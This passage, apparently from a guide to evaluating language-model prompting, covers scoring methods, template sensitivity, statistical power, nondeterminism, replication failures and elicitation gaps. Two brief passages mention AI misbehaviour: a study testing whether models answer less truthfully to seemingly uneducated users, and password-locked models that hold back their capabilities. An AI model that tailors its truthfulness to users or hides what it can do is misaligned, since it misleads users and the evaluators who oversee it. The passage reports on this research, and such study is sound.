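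Likelihood scoring can record an answer that the model would not have given. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "The answer is B". Almost all the probability for the first token then goes to "The". The evaluator compares the small probabilities left for the answer letters, perhaps 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B, and records A. A small change in layout can change which letter scores higher without changing what the model would write.

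String matching, in which a program looks for the expected text in a written reply, produced even larger spreads when Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with the expected answer.

### How an answer phrase created a 42-point gain

Kojima and colleagues' baseline is the clearest example of a scoring problem. They ran most of their tests twice, once with an answer phrase fitted to the type of question and once with the plain phrase "The answer is". The table gives accuracy and gain for both.

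| Dataset | Direct, fitted phrase (%) | Step by step, fitted phrase (%) | Gain | Direct, plain phrase (%) | Step by step, plain phrase (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |
| Date understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 | 33.6 | 61.8 | +28.2 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |
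| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 | 40.5 | +28.0 |

A score of 12.7% on StrategyQA's yes/no questions means that the model chose the wrong answer most of the time or, more plausibly, that the program found no "yes" or "no" in most replies. If 54.3% of the readable replies were correct, as with the plain phrase, only about 23% of all replies were readable. The 42-point gain on StrategyQA would then come from more readable replies, with no improvement in reasoning.

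The plain phrase lowered the baseline by almost 16 points on the date questions, which made the gain look larger. The choice of phrase hardly mattered on the word problems, so the plain phrase is not better in general. An evaluator can detect the problem by counting the replies without a readable answer in each condition, and should report that count with the gain.

Extraction errors can also favour the model. On multiple-choice questions, Kojima and colleagues' program took as the answer the first capital letter that could be an option. For a CommonsenseQA question about what is necessary for getting in shape, the model concluded that the answer was "B, C, and D". This rule extracts B, which matches the reference answer, although the model had not chosen between the three.

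Even a low rate of scoring errors matters if the errors affect only one condition. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with and without written reasoning, but the scoring program marks one in ten correct direct answers as wrong. Direct answers then score 54%, and asking for written reasoning seems to add 6 points.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring causes much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral series) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates that GPT-4o had produced by paraphrasing. They scored the answers with both the usual automatic method for each benchmark and a model judge,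 Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marked the reply correct or incorrect.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the usual scoring. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 points with the judge. The rankings also became more stable. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the last column, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

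| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | program that recognises equivalent expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
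| SimpleQA | none | – | 0.81 | 88 |

The first three rows compare likelihood scoring with a judge that reads written replies. Switching between them changes both how the model answers and how the evaluator scores. The improvement is therefore strong evidence against likelihood scoring but provides little evidence about string matching. NarrativeQA gives some evidence against crude matching, because counting shared words penalises a correct answer that is worded differently. On MATH, careful matching was already as stable as the judge.

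These results make it less likely that the large spreads reported in 2023 were a property of the models, but they are not conclusive, because Hua and colleagues used newer models and did not rescore Sclar and colleagues' replies.

Some sensitivity to the template also remained when people did the scoring. At least one template changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of all the questions they checked, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can hide this, because a template that corrects five answers and spoils five others leaves the average unchanged. These changes matter to someone who acts on individual answers, though perhaps not to someone comparing models. With the judge, the ranking of the four open-weight models on GPQA Diamond still depended considerably on the template.

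### Choosing a scoring method

String matching takes little computation, and anyone can rerun it on saved replies and get the same result. It suits numbers and option letters if the program recognises the forms models use, such as 0.5 and 1/2. It works badly when a correct answer can take many forms.

Likelihood scoring always produces an answer, so there are no unreadable replies. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and Hua and colleagues used it only for the open-weight models. It also doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it is poorly suited to a chain-of-thought condition.

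A model judge can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words, but it is also a language model, and its verdicts can depend on the wording of its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent versions of their instructions and had them choose the better of two replies, 20 times for each of ten questions. The change in wording reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Comparing a reply with a reference answer is easier, and judges do it more consistently. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge as with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main exception was the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, which varied by 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers and by 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

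Human checks are the standard against which other scoring methods are judged, but they are slow. Hua and colleagues' annotators had to score 3,600 answers to cover 300 questions. As a practical compromise, an evaluator can use string matching where the answer has a fixed form and send replies it can't parse to a model judge. A person can then check a random sample from each condition without knowing which condition a reply came from. The evaluator should publish the judge's exact prompt and model version.

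### Are current models still sensitive?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method of reasoning, and the third demanded only the letter. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts for any of the models.

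A non-significant difference can still be large, so Ku also tested whether the scores were equivalent to within 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight. These four models answered at least 97% of the questions correctly under every prompt, which left little room for any difference. Two small models with accuracies between 57% and 63% had plenty of room for one. Although Ku could not establish equivalence for them, their scores varied by no more than 1.5 points.

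Chance variation can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of these small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference, but on the larger set it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

Suggesting the desired conclusion in the prompt made little difference in one experiment. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from published studies. One prompt told the model to act as a supportive reviewer who expects the claim to hold, and another told it to act as a sceptical one. The share of studies in which the model closely recovered the original effect size differed by only 4 percentage points between the two prompts. That is about seven of the 169 usable studies, too few to show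 a clear effect. The result may not carry over to tasks without data, where the model's answers are less constrained.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity, mostly to damaged text. It applied changes that keep the meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. All eight models in the main comparison lost more accuracy from word-level changes than from paraphrases. These figures are for the worst of several changes, so a typical change lowers accuracy less. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its standard phrasing may have made some questions easier.

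Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in right and wrong answers into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the prompts. All the variation comes from the questions if a model gets every version of one question right and every version of another wrong, and all of it comes from the prompts if the model gets half of the versions of each question right. The prompts accounted for roughly half of the variation in most open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include some random variation between runs.

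A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it does not mean that most comparisons are unreliable. Using a chain of thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Sensitivity to phrasing could do the most harm in medicine, where *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) calls such unpredictability unacceptable, though the measured effect is more modest than this suggests. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, answered 100 questions sampled from a medical exam dataset. Their rate of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% when the wording changed and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. A loss of 5 points could still matter in a clinic, but some of the changes may have altered the meaning. In one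 example, the procedure replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument).

The same problem affects a much larger study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and used a model judge to score the replies from 1 to 100. Scores still varied between versions, so using a judge does not eliminate sensitivity to wording. However, some versions deliberately added ambiguity or irrelevant background, and a worse reply to an ambiguous request isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Scores also varied less for instructions with higher averages. Xie and colleagues treat this as a law of prompt stability, but the scale may explain part of it, because an average near 100 leaves little room for variation.

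These studies suggest that carefully rewording a prompt now makes little difference for strong reasoning models on questions with clear answers. Typos, ambiguity and weaker models remain a concern. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether wording will matter for a new model and task, but trying a few templates will usually show it.

### One template, several or a tuned one

An evaluator can use one template for every model, average over several, or tune a template for each model.

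| Approach | Comparability | Cost | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | Every model receives the same text, and scores are comparable with published ones that used it | One run per model | The template may suit some models better by chance |
| Several sampled templates | Every model receives the same set, and the result depends less on any one wording | One run per template, or less if the templates share out the questions | Lucky matches between template and model tend to average out |
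| A template tuned for each model | Models are compared at their best, under different prompts | Many trial runs and a separate set of questions | Fair only if every model gets the same amount of tuning |

A fixed template is enough for repeating an earlier test or tracking one model over time. Sampled templates are better for general claims, such as that one model is more accurate than another or that asking for reasoning helps. They matter most when the models' scores are similar. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that when the best models' scores are close, the effect of the prompt may be as large as the gap between them. An evaluator who tunes a template for each model should fix the number of attempts in advance and report accuracy on questions not used for tuning.

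### Sampling templates and reporting the spread

Sampling works best when the evaluator settles the details before seeing any scores:

1. List what may vary, such as the wording of the request, the labels, the punctuation and the option markers. Keep the factor under study out of this list. In a test of "Let's think step by step", the sentence stays fixed and the text around it varies.
2. Write a few versions of each part and combine them. Five requests, three layouts and two styles of option marker make 30 templates.
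3. Check that every template asks for the same thing, then draw some at random and record the draw.
4. Run each template on the same questions for every model and condition, with one scoring method.
5. Report the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest scores, and all the templates.

The table gives invented accuracies for two models under five sampled templates.

| Template | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A minus B |
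|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 68 | +4 |
| 2 | 64 | 67 | −3 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| 4 | 69 | 66 | +3 |
| 5 | 70 | 69 | +1 |
| Mean | 70.0 | 68.0 | +2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

An evaluator who used only template 3 would report that model A is 5 points better, and one who used only template 2 would report that model B is 3 points better. The mean difference is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2/√5, or 1.4 points. With five templates, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from −1.9 to 5.9. The test therefore doesn't show which model is more accurate across templates of this kind, but it suggests that model A depends more on the wording, which might matter more to a user than a 2-point lead.

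With 20 templates and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would shrink to between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and model A's lead would be clear for this set of questions. (A different set would add its own sampling error.)

An evaluator can estimate the average score over 20 templates with no more runs than a single template would take. For example, 1,000 questions can be divided at random among the templates, 50 for each, so long as every model is tested on the same pairings of question and template. However, 50 questions are too few to measure any one template well, so measuring the spread between templates or finding the worst wording takes more runs.

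## Repeating a result: sample size, model versions and replication studies

A second run of a test seldom gives exactly the same accuracy, even when the baseline, template and scoring rule are fixed. The questions are only a sample, the model's replies can vary, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. An evaluator has to know how much these factors can change the accuracy before treating a failed repeat as evidence against the original result.

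### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger pool of similar ones, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. With 150 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, each way.

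A gain has a larger error than a single accuracy because it is the difference between two uncertain accuracies. If the two conditions use separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). With 150 questions per condition and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 5.3 points and the 95% margin is about 10 points, so a measured gain of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 4,500 independent answers per condition, the margin falls to about 2 points.

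Most prompting studies use the same questions in both conditions, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only with the tested prompt, and c the number it gets right only in the baseline. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE_paired = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose a model answers 105 of 150 questions correctly in the baseline. With the prompt, 15 wrong answers become right and 3 right answers become wrong, a net gain of 12 questions, or 8 points. The unpaired formula gives an interval from −1.9 to 17.9 points, and the paired formula gives one from 2.6 to 13.4. Only the paired interval excludes zero, but readers can't calculate it if a paper reports only the two averages.

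Power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size. The table shows how many questions give 80% power at the usual 5% threshold when baseline accuracy is 70%. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the scores in the two conditions.

| True gain (points) | Questions per condition, separate sets | Questions, same set in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 4,000 |
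| 5 | 1,250 | 630 |
| 10 | 290 | 150 |

These formulas work badly on very small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% confidence intervals based on 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100%.

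### When 4,500 answers are worth fewer

A study that gives 750 questions to six models collects 4,500 answers per condition, but those answers are not independent. If a question has the wrong reference answer, all six models will probably miss it, and the six misses provide little more information than one. When m models answer each question and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5. The 4,500 answers then carry about as much information as 1,290 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 1.9 to 3.5 points.

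Using the same questions in both conditions has the opposite effect, because a bad question lowers accuracy in both and so has little influence on the gain. An evaluator can account for both effects by averaging each question's gain over the six models and treating the 750 averages as the sample.

The correction can be large. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 word problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each problem gives 1.62. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, grouping triples the standard error. The same applies to rewordings of a question, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical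 evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

### Why the same prompt can give different replies

Random sampling makes replies differ between runs at any temperature above zero. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

A temperature of zero removes the random choice of tokens, but replies can still differ because computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this order can change from one request to the next because a provider's server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware splits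 up the sums. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text. This has more chances to happen in a long chain of thought than in a one-word answer.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not remove the variation that batching causes. Users also have little control over a provider's hardware, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out. They can do more with an open-weight model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes evidence that higher-precision arithmetic makes results more stable, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical replies whatever the batch.

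For most studies, it is easier to measure the variation than to remove it. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its accuracy is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.

Adding questions reduces both terms, but collecting more replies to the same questions reduces only the second. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one reply per question, two replies cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many replies are collected.

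Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Its replies to each question would no longer vary, but its accuracy would differ more between the two questions, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that difference. In Miller's own example, lowering the temperature triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

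### Changed and withdrawn models

A provider can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's dated versions are supposed to stay the same, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, note that nobody has shown how far this is true. *Stochastic CHAOS* mentions one partial check, a "system_fingerprint" field that OpenAI provides to help users track changes.

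Models can also become unavailable within months. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial service in May and June 2026. By mid-August, the service had withdrawn four of them. Sarkar could still reanalyse the study using 293 saved raw outputs.

A team that wants others to be able to check its work should therefore record:

- the full model name with its dated version, the provider, and the dates of the first and last requests;
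- the temperature and other sampling settings, the seed, the reasoning setting, the token limit and the time limit for each request;
- for open-weight models, the exact model files, numerical precision, software version and type of processor;
- every prompt and raw reply, with the question's identifier and score.

### Rerunning published studies

Few published studies provide enough material for others to rerun them. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers reporting language-model experiments from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of those studies could be run. Two of the five reproduced partially, and three did not reproduce.

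Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to reconstruct the experiment. Only 29 reported the temperature, and eight did not name the model. The conferences' quality badges were also unreliable, since eight of the 16 papers with a badge for reusable materials had materials that were incomplete, broken or poorly documented.

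Missing version numbers also make the failed reruns hard to interpret. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 times and never got above 56%. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so they had to choose one. The difference could come from the version, the rebuilt software or a mistake in the original study.

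A successful rerun can also be misleading. When a study on finding security flaws in code was rerun 30 times, two thirds of the original figures fell within the range of the reruns. But one measure ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so almost any plausible original figure for that measure would have counted as reproduced.

### Five prompting techniques on new questions

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested published prompting techniques on new questions and models, which makes their study an attempted replication rather than a rerun. They chose 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks to avoid the errors they had found in the full sets, such as punctuation problems in 10.9% of CommonsenseQA questions. The other four benchmarks were StrategyQA, ScienceQA, the arithmetic collection NumGLUE and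 a set of cognitive reflection tests, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

The tests were run in June 2024 at temperature zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, giving 4,500 answers per condition. The table shows the average change in accuracy, rounded to whole points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect.

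| Technique | Text added to the question | Change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 0.80 |
| ExpertPrompting | a description of the model as an expert | +1 | 0.21 |
| EmotionPrompting | an appeal such as "This is very important to my career" | +1 | 0.74 |
| Sandbagging | a biography of a very educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Sandbagging | a biography of a very uneducated user | −1 | 0.27 |

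The fifth technique, Re-Reading, repeats the question before the model answers. It significantly improved both Llama models but none of the other four, including GPT-3.5, for which the original study had reported a gain.

The extended version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), added two models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a sixth technique, Rephrase-and-Respond. It again found no significant differences for nearly all the techniques.

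Two of these comparisons are not close tests of the original claims. The ExpertPrompting study had a model judge the quality of replies, not their accuracy. The sandbagging study used questions designed to test truthfulness, and measured whether models answer less truthfully when users seem uneducated. A model could give those users less truthful answers and still solve puzzles equally well for everyone.

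### Why did chain of thought show no gain?

The chain-of-thought result is the most surprising, given the large gains reported in 2022. Plausible explanations are that the questions involved little mathematics, that the models already reasoned in the baseline, and that the samples were too small.

The choice of questions partly explains the small gain. CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and ScienceQA mostly test knowledge, and chain-of-thought prompting adds little on such questions. Consistent with this, the largest gain was on NumGLUE, a mathematics benchmark, but it was only 2.8 points (p = 0.18), with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 7. Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average gain of 12.3 points in mathematics, which is well above this interval, so something else must also have reduced the gain.

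The most likely cause is that the models were already reasoning in the baseline. The baseline prompt told them to put the final answer after a marker but did not ask them to leave out their working. GPT-4o's baseline replies averaged 531 characters, far more than a bare answer needs, compared with 931 when it was told to think step by step. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as a sign that longer replies stop helping past a certain length. They also suspect that newer models reason by default.

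GPT-3.5's result is harder to explain this way because the model often answered without reasoning. One handpicked question asks in which state, the first alphabetically, many people play the fiddle. In the baseline, GPT-3.5 answered only "Alaska", although Alabama was also an option. It gained more from the chain-of-thought prompt than GPT-4o did, but not significantly.

With 150 questions, the test used by Vaugrante and colleagues would detect a true 10-point gain only about half the time. For example, Llama 3-70B's 8.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not significant. Its 11.3-point loss on StrategyQA was significant, but among 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The researchers used an unpaired test even though every condition had the same questions. A paired analysis of the same replies might detect more differences.

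Small samples cannot explain the overall result, because the margin of error across all models and benchmarks is only a few points. That rules out a large average gain, although gains on some benchmarks could have been offset by losses on others. The study is therefore good evidence that the sentence did little for the chat models of 2024 on a mixed set of questions. It is weak evidence against the 2022 findings, because those came from models that mostly did not reason unless prompted, and the largest gains then were on multi-step problems.

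### EmotionPrompt and its retests

The case against emotional prompts is stronger because the original evidence was weak. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) tested them on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and became known for a "relative performance improvement of 115%". A large relative improvement can be a small absolute one. For example, a rise from 2% to 4.3% is a relative improvement of 115%.

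The bigger problem is selective reporting, whatever the motive. The researchers tried 11 emotional sentences and based the headline figure on the best one for each comparison. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the paper's own published results over all 11, the relative improvement was 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% overall.

In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues then ran a much larger test of praise and threats, with hypotheses fixed in advance. They collected 28,000 answers from five 2026 models on four reasoning benchmarks, using the same questions in every condition. Accuracy was 0.04 points higher with praise than with threats, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.42. This interval is narrow enough to support the conclusion that praise and threats have nearly the same effect, which a non-significant result from 150 questions could not do.

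Both kinds of emotional prompt scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below a neutral one. That difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests (p about 0.06). Joshi and colleagues suspect that any irrelevant text distracts the model slightly, and a later test with unemotional distractions supports this. They label that test exploratory because they added it after seeing the main result.

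Accuracy with neutral prompts was already 88.9%, so even a perfect score would have been a relative improvement of only 12.5%. The study therefore can't show whether emotional prompts helped the much weaker models of 2023, only that they are not worth using on these benchmarks now.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight threats, tips and appeals on five models. Each model answered 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, 25 times under each prompt. Of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, 5 were significant on GPQA Diamond and 10 on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two per benchmark. Some of the significant differences were lower scores, because the models responded to a threatening email in the prompt and ignored the question. The clearest gain, of almost 10 points, came when Gemini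 2.0 Flash was told it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. That gain appeared on only one benchmark and for no other model.

Scores on single questions changed far more, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt can greatly affect performance on an individual question, but that nobody can predict which questions it will affect. Some of these changes are probably noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 replies has a standard error of 14 points. A 36-point change is then about 2.5 standard errors, and a change that large will sometimes happen by chance across so many questions and prompts.

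Prompt effects were equally inconsistent in text classification. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used about 703,000 requests to have four models classify messages from economics experiments. Changes to formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4. They affected the two Qwen models more, but the same change could help in one case and hurt in another. For the harder classifications, detailed instructions like those given to human annotators made much more difference.

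### A ranking that failed its own audit

Most of these replications checked someone else's claims, but Sarkar checked a ranking from their own study, the one in which half the models became unavailable. The study had asked each model several times to list the rules and other parts of a prompt, and ranked the models by how well their lists agreed. The agreement score is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, so two four-item lists that share three items score 3/5, or 0.6. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

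To test the ranking, Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The lowest-ranked model, gpt-oss:120b, stayed last in 99% of the draws, so the study could identify the least consistent model. The model above it kept its place in 86% of the draws, and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The study could not identify the most consistent model, because the top two each kept their places in only 68% of the draws. The top model's score also came from just three prompts, while the runner-up's came from 22.

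The results also depended on which round of testing the analysis used, because some prompts had been tested in more than one. Switching from one reasonable rule for choosing the round to another changed the scores of four of the eight models and lowered the share of cases with perfect agreement from 28% to 21%.

An earlier version of the study concluded that models from two developers were inaccessible. The audit found that the test software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, which may have excluded slow reasoning models. Sarkar withdrew the claim, though the cause remains uncertain because the models are no longer available. Of seven claims and assumptions examined, only the one about the least consistent model was supported.

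One specialised study can't show how common such problems are. But most of the audit's checks needed no new replies, so other teams can run the same checks on data they already have.

### Planning or judging a replication

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, conditions, sample size and analysis plan before collecting the results. This makes it harder to try 11 prompts and report only one, or to choose between two analysis rules after seeing what each gives. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for AI evaluations that includes pre-registration. Evaluators may depart from the registered plan if they document and explain the change. Carro and colleagues note that pre-registration tends to reduce false positives in medicine and psychology.

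Preregistration offers weaker protection in prompting research than in medicine, because a team can run a whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. A plan is more convincing if it covers questions nobody has written yet or a model not yet available.

The following checklist applies both to running a replication and to judging one:

1. **Identify the original claim.** Check whether it concerns the average prompt or the best one, accuracy or another measure, and points or relative improvement.
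2. **List every change from the original.** Rudyk and colleagues do this in a table that compares their goal, prompts, models, tasks and metrics with those of the study they partly replicated.
3. **Set the sample size.** Decide on the smallest gain that would matter and use enough questions to detect it.
4. **Register the plan.** Include the exact prompts, the rules for excluding replies and the main comparison. Label anything added later as exploratory.
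5. **Run the baseline twice.** The two runs should differ only by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.
6. **Include a change that should work.** For example, a chain of thought should beat a forced direct answer on GSM8K. If it doesn't, suspect the test software first.
7. **Count failed replies in each condition.** Report time-outs, cut-off replies and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
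8. **Analyse the gain question by question.** Keep repeated replies and rewordings of the same question together, and correct for the number of comparisons.
9. **Report the interval.** Conclude that a prompt has no useful effect only if the interval excludes every gain large enough to matter.
10. **Publish the raw replies.** Include the dates, model versions and settings, so that others can check the scoring after the model is gone.

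## When a simple prompt is too weak to show what a model can do

A model that fails a test under one simple prompt may still be able to pass it. Wei and colleagues raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9% by adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt, without changing the model. They concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language ...". Their own prompt also gives only a lower bound, since the same model later reached 74.4% with a stronger method.

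Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt in use, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Failures therefore can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a reasonable prompt that works.

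The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could get with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best possible score, so evaluators measure the gap against the strongest method they have tried. When PaLM 540B answers GSM8K questions directly, the gap is at least 56.5 points.

Rewording the questions can reveal some of the ability that a simple prompt misses. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models answered substantially more questions correctly under at least one paraphrase than under the original wording, especially models with moderate accuracy. Some of that difference is luck, because a model that guesses at random on a four-option question under five wordings will be right at least once 76% of the time.

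### Sampling several answers

Worked examples are the easiest addition to a prompt, but Cheng and colleagues found that they rarely helped recent models. Majority voting (self-consistency) samples n chains of thought and keeps the most common answer. It leaves the prompt unchanged but takes much more computation.

The table gives accuracy for PaLM 540B with one reply and with a vote over 40, as Kojima and colleagues report it.

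| Prompt | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", one reply | 36.1 | 63.1 | 43.0 | 66.1 |
| "Let's think step by step", vote over 40 | 46.5 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 89.0 |
| Worked examples, one reply | 35.8 | 79.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Worked examples, vote over 40 | 48.3 | 86.6 | 74.4 | – |

Voting also reduced the lead of worked examples over the single sentence on GSM8K from 13.9 points to 4.3.

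Voting, or taking the most common answer from many replies, can work even when most replies are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A large vote will almost always pick the right answer. But if a tempting misreading leads to the same wrong answer in 40% of replies, and the right answer stays at 30%, a large vote will almost always pick the wrong one. Accuracy on such questions cannot keep rising with more samples, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that it does, with diminishing returns after about 40.

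Forty samples use about 40 times as many output tokens as one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that most runs of about 1,000 questions on PaLM 540B took 2 to 12 hours on 192 of Google's AI chips. Also using 40 different sets of examples in the prompt raised the GSM8K score only from 74.4% to 75.4%.

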